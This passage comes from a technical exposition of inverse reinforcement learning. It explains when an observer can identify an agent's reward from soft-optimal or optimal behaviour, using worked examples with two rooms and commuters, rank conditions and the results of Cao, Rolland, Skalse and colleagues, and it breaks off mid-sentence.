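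Rust applied a model of this kind to the replacement of bus engines in 1987. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed that an observer can work back from choice probabilities to differences in value, which for Gumbel shocks means taking the logarithm of the ratio of two frequencies. Magnac and Thesmar then established the limit of this approach in 2002, nineteen years before Cao and colleagues. In Kang's restatement, two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same policy if and only if some function Φ of the state satisfies

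$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s').$$

This is the same ambiguity as the free choice of $v$, since Φ is the difference between the two value functions.

Economists usually deal with it by fixing the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, often at zero. If the temperature is 1 and the anchor action $a_s$ pays nothing, the choice rule becomes an equation for the value function alone:

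$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_s)\, V(s') - \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

In the two rooms, with staying as the anchor, the equation for room A is $V$(A) = 0.5$V$(A) + 1.609, so $V$(A) = 3.219. Similarly, $V$(B) = 0.446, and the observer obtains the switching reward. With switching as the anchor, the observer would conclude that the reward for staying is −0.924 in A and 0.924 in B.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which policies the model can fit. For the same reason, a good fit is not evidence that the anchor is right. The observer needs some outside reason to believe that the anchor action has zero reward. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that a researcher might reasonably assign zero immediate reward to an outside option, such as buying nothing. They also generalise the method so that the observer can fix any known weighted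 average of the rewards in each state. If the observer requires the rewards for staying and switching to average zero in each room, they obtain the arrival reward, shifted by a constant.

### Questions that don't require the true reward

Some questions have the same answer for every reward that fits. Suppose the agent starts in A, and the observer wants to know how much more discounted reward it would get by going to B and staying there than by staying in A for ever. With the room reward, the agent receives 2.773 at every step after the first, which is worth 2.773 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2.773. With the arrival reward, it receives 1.386 at every step, which is worth 1.386 × 2 = 2.773. With the switching reward, it receives 2.773 once. Staying in A is worth zero under all three rewards, so the difference is always 2.773.

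van der Laan and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Changing from one fitting reward to another shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. The observer can even use the logarithm of the observed policy, log π(a|s), as a stand-in for the reward. They show that the stand-in also predicts how a soft-optimal agent would behave if some of its actions were no longer available. An observer who knew how often the commuter took each route could therefore forecast what she would do if the café closed, without knowing how much she enjoys the café itself.

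These results hold only for the discount factor and transition probabilities that produced the behaviour. If the observer evaluates the same two plans with a discount factor of 0.9, going to B is better by about 25 under the room reward, 13.9 under the arrival reward and 2.8 under the switching reward.

In 2025, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues published a framework that gives economists and machine-learning researchers a common method for estimating rewards from a fixed record of behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/$n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. In their measure of error, a change in the reward counts more if it has more effect on how well the reward fits the behaviour, and a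 change that does not affect the fit does not count at all. The observer therefore soon learns whatever the behaviour can reveal, but more demonstrations still do not help the observer choose between the room reward and the switching reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extend the theory of identifiability from finite lists of states and actions to general spaces, including continuous ones.

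### Temperature and scale

Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the observer knows the temperature. If both the reward and the temperature double, every $Q(s,a)/\lambda$ stays the same, and so does the policy. In the two rooms, a room reward of 5.545 with a temperature of 2 produces the same behaviour as a reward of 2.773 with a temperature of 1. An observer who doesn't know the temperature therefore can't tell whether an agent has strong preferences but chooses carelessly, or has weaker preferences and chooses more carefully.

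This makes it hard to compare agents. The neighbour took the main road only one morning in 2,000, which seemed to show that she likes the river far more than the first cyclist does. But if the first cyclist's temperature were 0.095, she too would take the road only one morning in 2,000, with her rewards unchanged. van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1, which amounts to measuring rewards in units of the agent's own noise. Once the observer has chosen $v$, ratios between one agent's rewards are still meaningful in these units, but comparing two agents requires some evidence that their temperatures are the same.

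### Inference that treats the agent as short-sighted

*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that grew out of Ziebart and colleagues' work. In a common version, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues compared this with the trajectories of a soft-optimal agent and concluded that this version implicitly assumes π(a|s) to be proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$. The immediate reward $r(s,a)$ replaces $Q(s,a)$, as if all states were equally valuable and the agent never looked ahead.

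Under this assumption, the method can still fit the observed policy, because the observer may choose any value function, including a constant one. But the assumption determines which reward the method finds. In the two rooms, the method finds the arrival reward even if the agent has the room reward, so an observer would mistake the long-term benefit of being in B for an immediate benefit of going there. The criticism applies mainly when actions have uncertain outcomes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that if every action has a certain outcome, the trajectory formula is also consistent with a forward-looking soft-optimal agent.

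Kang makes a similar point about the method Fu and colleagues used to teach their damaged robot to crawl. That method trains one program to distinguish the expert's moves from a learner's, while training the learner to make them indistinguishable. If the training succeeds perfectly and transitions are deterministic, the program's score for each move equals log π(a|s), which an observer could have found by counting the expert's choices. Inferring a reward from this score requires further assumptions.

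*Maximum causal entropy*, a version from 2010, avoids the short-sightedness by pairing each candidate reward with the policy of a soft-optimal agent that looks ahead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, given unlimited data, this gives the same answer as choosing the reward that makes the observed actions most likely.

### How much depends on the form of the noise?

The observer learns more here than from an optimal agent only because of the formula that converts choice frequencies into differences in value. Suppose the agent in the two rooms always knows which move is better but chooses the worse one a fifth of the time, however much is at stake. Rawat and Rust explain that engineers use a rule like this, called ε-greedy, to make a learning program keep trying inferior actions. The agent that errs this way also ends up in B with probability 0.8, whether being in B is worth 0.01 more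 to it or 100 more. An observer who assumed soft-optimal choice and a reward for being in a room would estimate the difference as 2.773 in both cases.

Milder changes to the noise do less damage. Suppose the hidden shocks follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one, scaled so that a frequency of 80 percent still corresponds to a difference in value of 1.386. The neighbour's choice of the rarer route on one morning in 2,000 then implies a difference of 5.4 between her routes instead of 7.6. The two distributions give similar answers for frequencies near 50 percent, but the answers for rare actions depend heavily on the shape of the noise, and the frequencies of rare actions are also the hardest to estimate.

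The assumption that the shocks are independent can also fail. If the cyclist avoids the river when the path is muddy, and mud lasts for a week, the shocks on successive days are correlated. Shocks to similar actions may be correlated too. Suppose the city opens an identical path on the opposite bank. Under the choice rule, the new path is a separate action with its own shock, so the predicted share of mornings by the river rises from 67 to 80 percent. But a cyclist who sees no difference between the banks has no reason to ride by the river more often.

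An observer can't detect a wrong assumption of this kind from the policy alone. Cao and colleagues proved that any policy that uses every action is soft-optimal for some reward, at any temperature, so the slipping agent's behaviour fits the model perfectly. Kang notes that an observer who records only states and actions cannot tell whether an agent has a taste for randomness or responds to hidden shocks. Recording more of the circumstances might help. If the cyclist's choices became predictable once the observer also recorded the mud and the letters to post, this would favour hidden shocks.

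The reasons for adopting the model are partly practical. Cao and colleagues introduce the entropy bonus because it makes the policy change smoothly with the reward and encourages exploration. Rawat and Rust describe how Haarnoja and colleagues used it in 2017 to keep a learning program trying all its actions. These are good reasons to build a machine this way, but they aren't evidence about how cyclists or rats choose. The economists' account gives a better reason to expect some noise, since observers rarely see everything that affects a decision. It doesn't explain why the noise should follow a Gumbel distribution, however.

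A weaker assumption still lets the observer rank all the actions in a state by value, whereas an optimal agent reveals only which one is best. If the hidden shocks are independent and have the same distribution for every action, whatever that distribution is, the agent takes better actions more often. The observer can't tell how much better one action is than another, though. Even the ranking can be wrong if the agent's errors are systematic, because the observer will rank too high any action that the agent consistently overrates.

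## When do more environments or a restricted reward settle the matter?

An observer who knows a soft-optimal agent's policy exactly learns nothing more about its reward by watching it longer under the same conditions. To narrow down the reward further, the observer can change the environment or the discount factor and watch again, or can assume something about the form of the reward. Making an assumption avoids the effort of arranging new conditions, but the assumption may be false.

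### Experiments on an optimal agent

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* is ambiguity that no experiment could resolve, such as the units of the reward or whether it is constant. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment the observer has tried but would lead to different behaviour in another. For example, the rewards (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.9, 0, 1) for the rat in three chambers fit equally well until someone closes the right-hand chamber.

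Amin and Singh fix the units by rescaling every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They then prove that an observer can use experiments to find all the values in between, to any precision, if the agent is optimal, its reward depends only on the state, and the observer can build any environment on the same set of states.

In their method, the observer first finds the best and worst states. The observer pairs the states and gives the agent two actions in each state, staying there or moving to the other state of the pair. If the agent stays in one state and leaves the other, the state where it stays has at least as high a reward. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.

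The observer then offers a gamble in each remaining state. One action keeps the agent there for ever, and the other sends it for ever to the worst state with probability α or to the best state with probability 1 − α. An agent that is indifferent between the two must value its present state at 1 − α. To find this α, the observer starts at 0.5, then raises it if the agent gambles and lowers it if the agent stays. A rat with the rewards (0, 0.9, 1) will leave the middle chamber when α is below 0.1 and stay when α is above 0.1. Each experiment halves the remaining range, so seven are enough to place the middle chamber's reward within 0.01 of its true value.

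Each experiment tests every state at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments would be enough. However, the observer has to see the agent's whole policy in each of them.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an observer could control an environment so completely. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a step in the bottom corner end in the top one. Moving walls can still be informative. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. This behaviour doesn't show whether x is the only rewarding square or whether a square y on some of these paths also has a reward. If the walls are then moved so that y is four steps away and x is eleven, and the agent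 goes to y and stays there, the reward of y must be at least $0.8^7$, or about 21 percent, of the reward of x, given a discount factor of 0.8.

When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh pick them one at a time. They measure the observer's ignorance by the volume of the set of rewards that still fit the observed behaviour, and at each step they pick the environment whose worst-case outcome removes the most volume. Because an experiment never removes more volume late in a series than it would have removed earlier, they can prove that this greedy method needs at most $n \ln(V/\varepsilon)$ experiments to come within $\varepsilon$ of what the best plan guarantees with $n$ experiments, where $V$ is an upper bound on the initial volume.

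Amin and Singh tested this on 10-by-10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. An observer who used a single maze and the maximum-margin rule misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5, even with the best choice of maze and penalty. They report that choosing a series of mazes to reduce the volume was an effective way to identify the reward.

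### A second discount factor

A soft-optimal agent's choices show how much better one action is than another, so the observer needs far fewer environments. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward function and the observer knows their temperature, λ. Their policies are π and π̃, and they may have different discount factors, γ and γ̃, or face different transition probabilities, $P$ and $\tilde P$. Each policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of an unknown value function. Because the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

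$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s) = \lambda \log \tilde\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde v(s') + \tilde v(s).$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this is a system of $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, the values of $v$ and $\tilde v$. If two different solutions exist, subtracting one from the other removes the policies and leaves a pair of functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ with

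$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s').$$

Cao and colleagues call the two decision problems *value-distinguishing* if this can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The observer then knows a value function, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. If no reward fits both policies, the system has no solution.

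The two rooms from the previous section satisfy this condition if the agents' discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. For staying, the equation gives 0.5$w$ = 0.1$\tilde w$ in both rooms, so $\tilde w$ = 5$w$. Substituting this into the equation for switching from A to B gives $w$(A) − 0.5$w$(B) = 5$w$(A) − 4.5$w$(B), so $w$(A) = $w$(B), and $w$ is constant.

This means that the observer can find the reward by watching the agent again with a discount factor of 0.9. Let $D$ be the unknown difference $v$(B) − $v$(A) at the original discount factor of 0.5. The rewards that fit the first policy have two properties:

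- in either room, the move that ends in B pays 1.386 − 0.5$D$ more than the move that ends in A;
- a move from B pays $D$ more than a move from A with the same destination.

Because of the second property, being in B is always worth $D$ more than being in A, whatever the discount factor. With a new discount factor γ′, the value of ending in B therefore exceeds the value of ending in A by

$$1.386 - 0.5D + \gamma' D = 1.386 + (\gamma' - 0.5)D.$$

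At a temperature of 1, this difference is the log odds of ending in B. The room reward has $D$ = 2.773, so at γ′ = 0.9 the log odds are 1.386 + 0.4 × 2.773 = 2.495 and the probability is 0.924. The table shows the same calculation for the other rewards, and for an agent making its last move, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.

| Reward | $D$ | Ends in B, last move | Ends in B, γ = 0.5 | Ends in B, γ = 0.9 |
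|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 2.773 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.924 |
| Arrival | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Switching | −2.773 | 0.941 | 0.8 | 0.569 |

One more observed frequency separates these three rewards from each other and from every other reward that fitted the first policy. If the agent ends in B with probability 0.924, the log odds are 2.495, so $D$ must be (2.495 − 1.386)/0.4 = 2.773.

An experimenter can lower an agent's effective discount factor by ending the task at random. If the task ends with probability 4/9 after each move, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 plans as if its discount factor were 0.5. Changing the transition probabilities can also identify the reward, but only if the reward for each action in each state stays the same. If the door between the rooms starts to stick, an agent with the arrival reward gets less on average from trying to go from A to B, so its policies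 before and after the change come from different rewards for that action.

Cao and colleagues note that two environments are typically enough, and that the observer also learns the scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh's observer cannot learn. For control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, like those Kalman studied, they find that changing the discount factor is always enough.

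### When the two agents differ

The observer can also use the second policy to check the model, which the first policy alone did not allow. In the two rooms, every reward that fits at γ = 0.5 implies that at γ = 0.9 the agent will end in B equally often from either room. If the agent instead ends in B with probability 0.9 from room A and 0.6 from room B, no single reward fits both policies.

But two agents can pass this check without having the same reward. Suppose both care only about arriving in B, and the reward for arriving is 1.386 for the first and 2.495 for the second. They end in B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.924, just as two agents with the room reward would. An observer who assumes the reward is shared will wrongly conclude that both like being in B. The observer would make the same mistake if both agents had an arrival reward of 1.386 but the second had a temperature of 0.56 instead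 of 1.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest watching a single agent whose environment changes, which avoids comparing different agents. They think this would be particularly useful in economics and finance, where conditions change constantly. For this to work, the agent has to adapt fully to each change while its reward stays the same. Even then, a bias that the agent has in every environment could mislead the observer.

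### How different must the conditions be?

In practice, the observer estimates both policies from a limited number of choices. Suppose an agent with the arrival reward ends in B with probability 0.8, but the observer estimates 0.808 at the second discount factor. This error changes the log odds by about 0.05. If the second discount factor is 0.9, the observer divides the error by 0.4 and gets $D$ = 0.13 instead of 0. This is still clearly closest to the value for the arrival reward. If the second discount factor is 0.51, the observer divides the error by 0.01 and gets $D$ = 5, so the agent would seem to like being in B even more than an agent with the room reward does.

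Both pairs of discount factors are value-distinguishing, so either would identify the reward if the policies were known exactly. According to Cao and colleagues, the stability of the answer depends on how well *conditioned* the linear system is, which they measure by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second-smallest. A singular value measures how strongly a particular combination of the unknowns affects the equations. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward has no effect on behaviour. If the second-smallest is close to zero, some other change to the reward has almost no effect either, and small errors in the policies lead to large errors in the reward. In the two rooms, this ratio is about 7.5 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and about 250 for 0.5 and 0.51.

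### A test the observer can compute

Whether two problems are value-distinguishing depends on all possible pairs of functions, which makes the definition hard to check. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation with the transition tables. They showed that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

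The superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two agents. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has, which here is the number of equations that give new information about the $2n$ unknown values. A rank of $2n - 1$ leaves only the constant undetermined. For the two rooms, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give the required rank of 3. Two equal discount factors give a rank of 2, because the second agent adds no information to the first. A larger matrix of the same kind covers three or more agents.

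Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random tasks with 18 states and 5 actions, and found a rank of 35 every time, the 2 × 18 − 1 they needed. They also tested a grid of 100 squares in which a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. There they could identify the reward from two agents with the same discount factor but different amounts of randomness in their moves (0.4 and 0.2), or with the same randomness but different discount factors.

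An observer who has only estimated the transition probabilities can't rely on the rank alone, since a tiny error can change it. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in each transition table and $k$ is the number of actions. In the two rooms, this allows an $\varepsilon$ of 0.18 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but only 0.009 for 0.5 and 0.51. They also show that their results still hold if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus, so the noise doesn't have to follow one particular formula. The observer still needs to know which function applies.

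### Preferences that no environment can expose

An observer cannot identify some parts of a reward, however many agents they watch. Suppose the cyclist enjoys sunshine. Nothing she does affects the weather, so a bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to the value of every route and doesn't change her choices. Rolland and colleagues call a variable like the weather *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or anything else in the environment. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, the observer cannot identify the reward from any number of agents, even up to a constant.

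The remaining ambiguity in the reward often makes no difference to predictions. If observing an agent in a third environment would not narrow the reward further, every reward that fits the first two agents also predicts what the third will do. Rolland and colleagues express this as another condition on ranks and show that it is necessary and sufficient. They tested it on a grid of 400 states in which a changing wind pushed the agent. Observing agents under different wind distributions narrowed the reward up to the fourth agent. More agents did not narrow it further, but the reward recovered from four agents produced the right policy under a new wind distribution.

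They also studied a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm's state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and the firm can't influence productivity. They compared two environments in which random changes in productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552, far below the 799 that identification requires. Yet the two policies together were enough to predict how the firm would invest when the standard deviation rose to 0.6.

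The cyclist's taste for sunshine would matter if she could choose between jobs in a sunny city and a rainy one. The weather she experiences would then depend on her action, and an observer who had only watched her commute would have no basis for predicting her choice.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer who can watch only one agent in one environment has to restrict the reward instead. A common restriction is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. If two actions in the same state pay the same, the agent can prefer one of them only because of where it leads, so

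$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, v(s').$$

In the two rooms, this becomes 1.386 = 0.5$D$, which gives the room reward. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones whose average after a move is the same for every action. When each action has a certain outcome, this condition holds if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are *linked* if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If outcomes are uncertain, the same test works provided that each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

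For example, suppose a commuter's morning states all lead to evening states and her evening states all lead to morning states, so no morning state is linked to an evening one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the observer can add 9 to the reward of every morning state and subtract 10 from the reward of every evening state without changing which actions are best for her. Starting from any morning, the discounted changes cancel, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and starting from any evening, they add up to −10 whatever she does. The observer can compare mornings with each other and evenings with each other, but can't tell whether she prefers mornings to evenings.

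Fu and colleagues relied on similar conditions for the method they used with the four-legged robot. Cao and colleagues object that these conditions leave the role of the actions unclear and are too weak on some readings. If an agent has only one action, all its states may be linked, but its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. Kang lists four requirements for Fu and colleagues' method to recover the reward: a state-only reward, deterministic outcomes, a suitably connected environment that the data cover, and training that converges perfectly. He argues that the ambiguity returns if any of them fails.

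Some policies are inconsistent with a state-only reward. If the agent in the two rooms ended in B with probability 0.8 from room A but 0.6 from room B, the equation would require two different values of $D$. The policy in the example is consistent with a state-only reward, but the agent could still have the arrival reward or the switching reward. If it had the arrival reward, an observer who assumed a state-only reward would predict that it ends in B with probability 0.924 at a discount factor of 0.9, when the true probability is 0.8.

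Rolland and colleagues found that observing behaviour with a second discount factor identifies an unrestricted reward under exactly the same condition on the environment as is needed to identify a state-only reward from a single agent. So wherever assuming a state-only reward would make the reward identifiable, an observer who can change the discount factor does not need that assumption and can also check whether it is true.

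### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, an agent's policy changes as the end approaches because there is less future to plan for. In 2021, Kim and colleagues used this change to identify rewards that depend on the state and action but not on time. Their result covered deterministic environments with no extra reward at the end. Cao and colleagues extended it to environments with random outcomes and to any final reward that the observer knows.

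In the two-room example, two moves are enough to tell the three rewards apart. With a discount factor of 0.5, agents with the room, arrival and switching rewards are equally likely to go from A to B on the first move, but their last moves differ, as the table of the three rewards shows. The last move depends only on immediate rewards, so comparing it with the first move shows how much the agent valued its position between the two moves.

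Cao and colleagues give two conditions for this to work in general. *Full access* means that, by the last decision, the agent could be in any state. An agent that must alternate between two rooms doesn't have full access, because its starting room and the number of steps determine which room it is in. The second condition uses the discounted time that the agent expects to spend in each state. Each sequence of actions gives a list of these times, and *full action-rank* means that there are as many linearly independent lists as there are states. When the agent has full access, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the agent has full action-rank.

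The observer may need more steps than there are states to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues give an example in which an agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The agent can return to A in two or three steps, and they show that seven steps are enough to identify the reward.

The assumption that rewards don't change over time is doubtful for agents that become tired or hungry. Suppose an agent in the two rooms cares about arriving in B on its first move but has lost interest in everything by its last move. It goes to B with probability 0.8 and then chooses at random, just as an agent with the room reward does. An observer who assumed a constant reward would mistake the agent's loss of interest for foresight.

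### Rewards that change rarely

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) relax the assumption of a constant reward in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They look for an explanation of the policy in which the reward changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the policy and then starting a new one. They prove that this minimises the number of changes.

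They tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, with a reward that changed at five random times. The algorithm found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million observed runs. It found an average of 3.5 changes from 1 million runs and 1.1 from 200,000. With less data, the observer has to allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a reward that changes fewer times is enough to explain the observed behaviour.

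The guarantee covers the number of changes, but several rewards may still fit the behaviour within an interval, especially a short one. If the agent's reward drifts a little at every step, favouring few changes will make the drift appear as a few sudden jumps.

### Rewards built from a few features

Many observers assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights are unknown. For the investing firm, Rolland and colleagues used output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. This reduced the unknowns from 8,000, one for each combination of the 400 states and 20 actions, to three. The observer identified the weights exactly from the two policies, even though the firm still can't control productivity. The observer also learned the constant, because no weighted sum of these features gives the same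 nonzero reward everywhere.

Features help less if one can have the same effect on behaviour as another. Suppose the reward in the two rooms combines a weight $w_1$ for being in B and a weight $w_2$ for arriving in B. At a discount factor of 0.5, the observer can learn from the policy only that 0.5$w_1$ + $w_2$ = 1.386, which doesn't determine either weight. A second policy, at a discount factor of 0.9, gives the value of 0.9$w_1$ + $w_2$, and the two equations together determine both weights. An observer who left out the arrival feature would have found a value for $w_1$ from the first policy alone, but it would be wrong if the agent cared about arriving.

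Shehab and colleagues also tried to find the features themselves. They assumed that the rewards at all time steps are mixtures of the same few unknown features, and looked for the solution with the fewest features. Minimising that number directly is hard, so they minimised a related quantity that is easier to compute. In a simulated task where an agent's interest shifted between home and water, this method recovered both features.

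They then used the recovered rewards to predict behaviour in a grid with blocked passages. The predictions scored −1.252 on a measure of fit, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 and −1.355 for two earlier methods. The test made it somewhat easier for the new method to do better, because the true reward changed and the method that scored −1.324 assumes a constant reward.

### Fixing the reward of one action

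Economists set the reward of an anchor action to zero, and this approach assumes the least about the environment. The observer can then identify every other reward from a single policy, however the states are connected. In the two-room example, fixing the reward for staying determines the reward for switching.

The anchor action's reward doesn't have to be zero, as long as it is the same in every state. The observer then recovers the true reward minus that constant, and the difference has no effect on behaviour. Kang explains that in Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its payoff is part of the model's specification. Assuming a constant payoff is reasonable if a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one, but less so if worn engines have a lower resale value. The net cost of replacement would then be higher at high mileage, and the observer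 would misjudge the cost of keeping an old engine running.

With the room reward, an agent gets 2.773 for staying in B and zero for staying in A. At a discount factor of 0.9, an observer who sets both to zero will predict that the agent ends in B 57 percent of the time, but it will do so 92 percent of the time. The anchor therefore affects the model's predictions when the discount factor or the environment changes, although Kang calls it a normalisation.

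## What can be done with a reward that is only partly known?

Many uses of a reward function need only part of the information in it. To predict whether cyclists will switch to the main road when the river path closes, a city council doesn't need to know how much they enjoy sunshine. If every reward function that fits the behaviour leads to the same answer, the observer can use any of them.

### When ambiguity is harmless

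Skalse and Abate turn this idea into a general test. A given kind of evidence, such as an agent's optimal policy in one environment, sorts all possible reward functions into classes. Two rewards are in the same class if they would produce exactly the same evidence. Unlimited data would therefore show which class contains the true reward, but not which member of the class it is. A task also sorts reward functions, according to the answer that each one gives. If $f(R)$ is the evidence that a reward $R$ produces and $g(R)$ is the answer to the task, the ambiguity is harmless when, for every pair of rewards,

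$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

For example, if an optimal commuter stops at the café, her route doesn't show whether riding straight to the office has a reward of 5 or −50. Her best route on an ordinary day is the same either way, but the difference matters for predicting what she will do when the café closes.

The test applies to any kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues used an earlier version of it to compare expert demonstrations with people's judgements about which of two trajectories is better.

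Skalse and Abate also show that if a quantity leaves the reward ambiguous, anything an observer or agent computes from that quantity leaves at least the same ambiguity. For example, the values $Q(s,a)$ depend only on the average reward over the possible next states, so an observer cannot learn how the reward varies among those states from any policy computed from these values, whatever form the agent's noise takes.

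### Using the reward in the same environment

Skalse and Abate compare three models of the agent. Two of them, the optimal agent and the soft-optimal agent, are familiar from earlier sections. The third is the *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which chooses with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\lambda}},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after. This agent makes mistakes but plans as if the present move were the last on which it could make one. A soft-optimal agent takes its later randomness into account, which gives extra value to states where it will have several good options.

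The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models leave the same classes of rewards indistinguishable. In both models, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, by a redistribution of reward among next states that leaves the average unchanged, or by both. All the rewards in such a class order policies the same way, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. An optimal agent's behaviour reveals less about its reward, because the rewards in its class have the same best policies but can order the others differently.

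| Model of the agent | Shows which policies are best | Shows the order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using all its best actions | Yes | No |
| Optimal, with another rule for ties | No | No |
| Boltzmann-rational | Yes | Yes |
| Soft-optimal | Yes | Yes |

The entries for optimal agents have minor exceptions, such as an environment with one state and two actions, where knowing the better action determines the whole order. The second row matters more in practice. If an agent may pick any of several equally good actions, the zero reward fits everything it does, and a machine trained on that reward could learn any behaviour.

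Knowing how all policies rank is useful when the best one becomes unavailable, as when the café closes, but the observer still has to know which model of the agent is right. The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models divide rewards into the same classes, but they can match the same observed policy to different classes because they differ in how the agent values its future.

### Using the reward after a change

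These guarantees no longer hold when the environment or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three models, if the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, some class contains two rewards with different optimal policies in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect if the agent's actions affect what happens next.

They also measure each class's diameter, which is how far apart its rewards can be. The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1 and limits how much an agent can lose by pursuing one when the other is the true reward. After any such change, every class has a diameter of 1, the greatest possible. This is surprising, because one would expect a reward inferred under almost the same conditions to be almost right.

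The two-room example shows why it need not be. At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent ends in B with probability 0.8. One reward that fits this behaviour adds about 500 for a move that ends in B and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for the next move, which starts there. At a discount factor of 0.5 the later penalty counts as 500, so it offsets the bonus except for the advantage of 1.386 that produces the observed behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.51 the penalty counts as 510, which makes ending in B worse by 8.6, and the agent would do it about once in 5,500 moves. Reversing the signs of the bonus and the penalty gives a reward that still fits the behaviour at 0.5 but predicts that the agent will almost always end in B at 0.51.

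A similar trick works for transition probabilities. Suppose a door opens on 90 percent of attempts. We add 1,000 to the agent's reward when it gets through and subtract 9,000 when the door is stuck. This addition averages zero, so it doesn't affect behaviour. If someone oils the door and it opens on 91 percent of attempts, the same addition averages 100 per attempt.

Both examples depend on enormous rewards that nearly cancel. An observer with some reason to limit the size of rewards can rule these out, which makes small changes fairly safe but does little for large ones. If every reward in the two rooms lies between −10 and 10, then under the rewards that fit, the agent will end in B between 78 and 82 percent of the time at a discount factor of 0.51. At a discount factor of 0.9, the range is from 3 percent to more than 99.9 percent.

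Some changes are safe without any such limit. Suppose an experimenter adds one unit of reward to every move that ends in B and leaves the rooms and the discount factor alone. Two rewards that differed by a potential shaping still differ by the same shaping afterwards, so they still produce the same policy. The room, arrival and switching rewards all give a probability of 0.916 that the agent will now end in B. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), who also found that a partly identified reward is sometimes enough to predict behaviour under new conditions, while other predictions depend heavily on the assumptions used to pick a single reward.

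### Training in a new environment

Rolland and colleagues used a rank condition to show that watching agents in more than one environment can make a partly known reward safe to use in another.

For a soft-optimal agent in environment 1, two fitting rewards differ by some function of the form

$$v(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P^1(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

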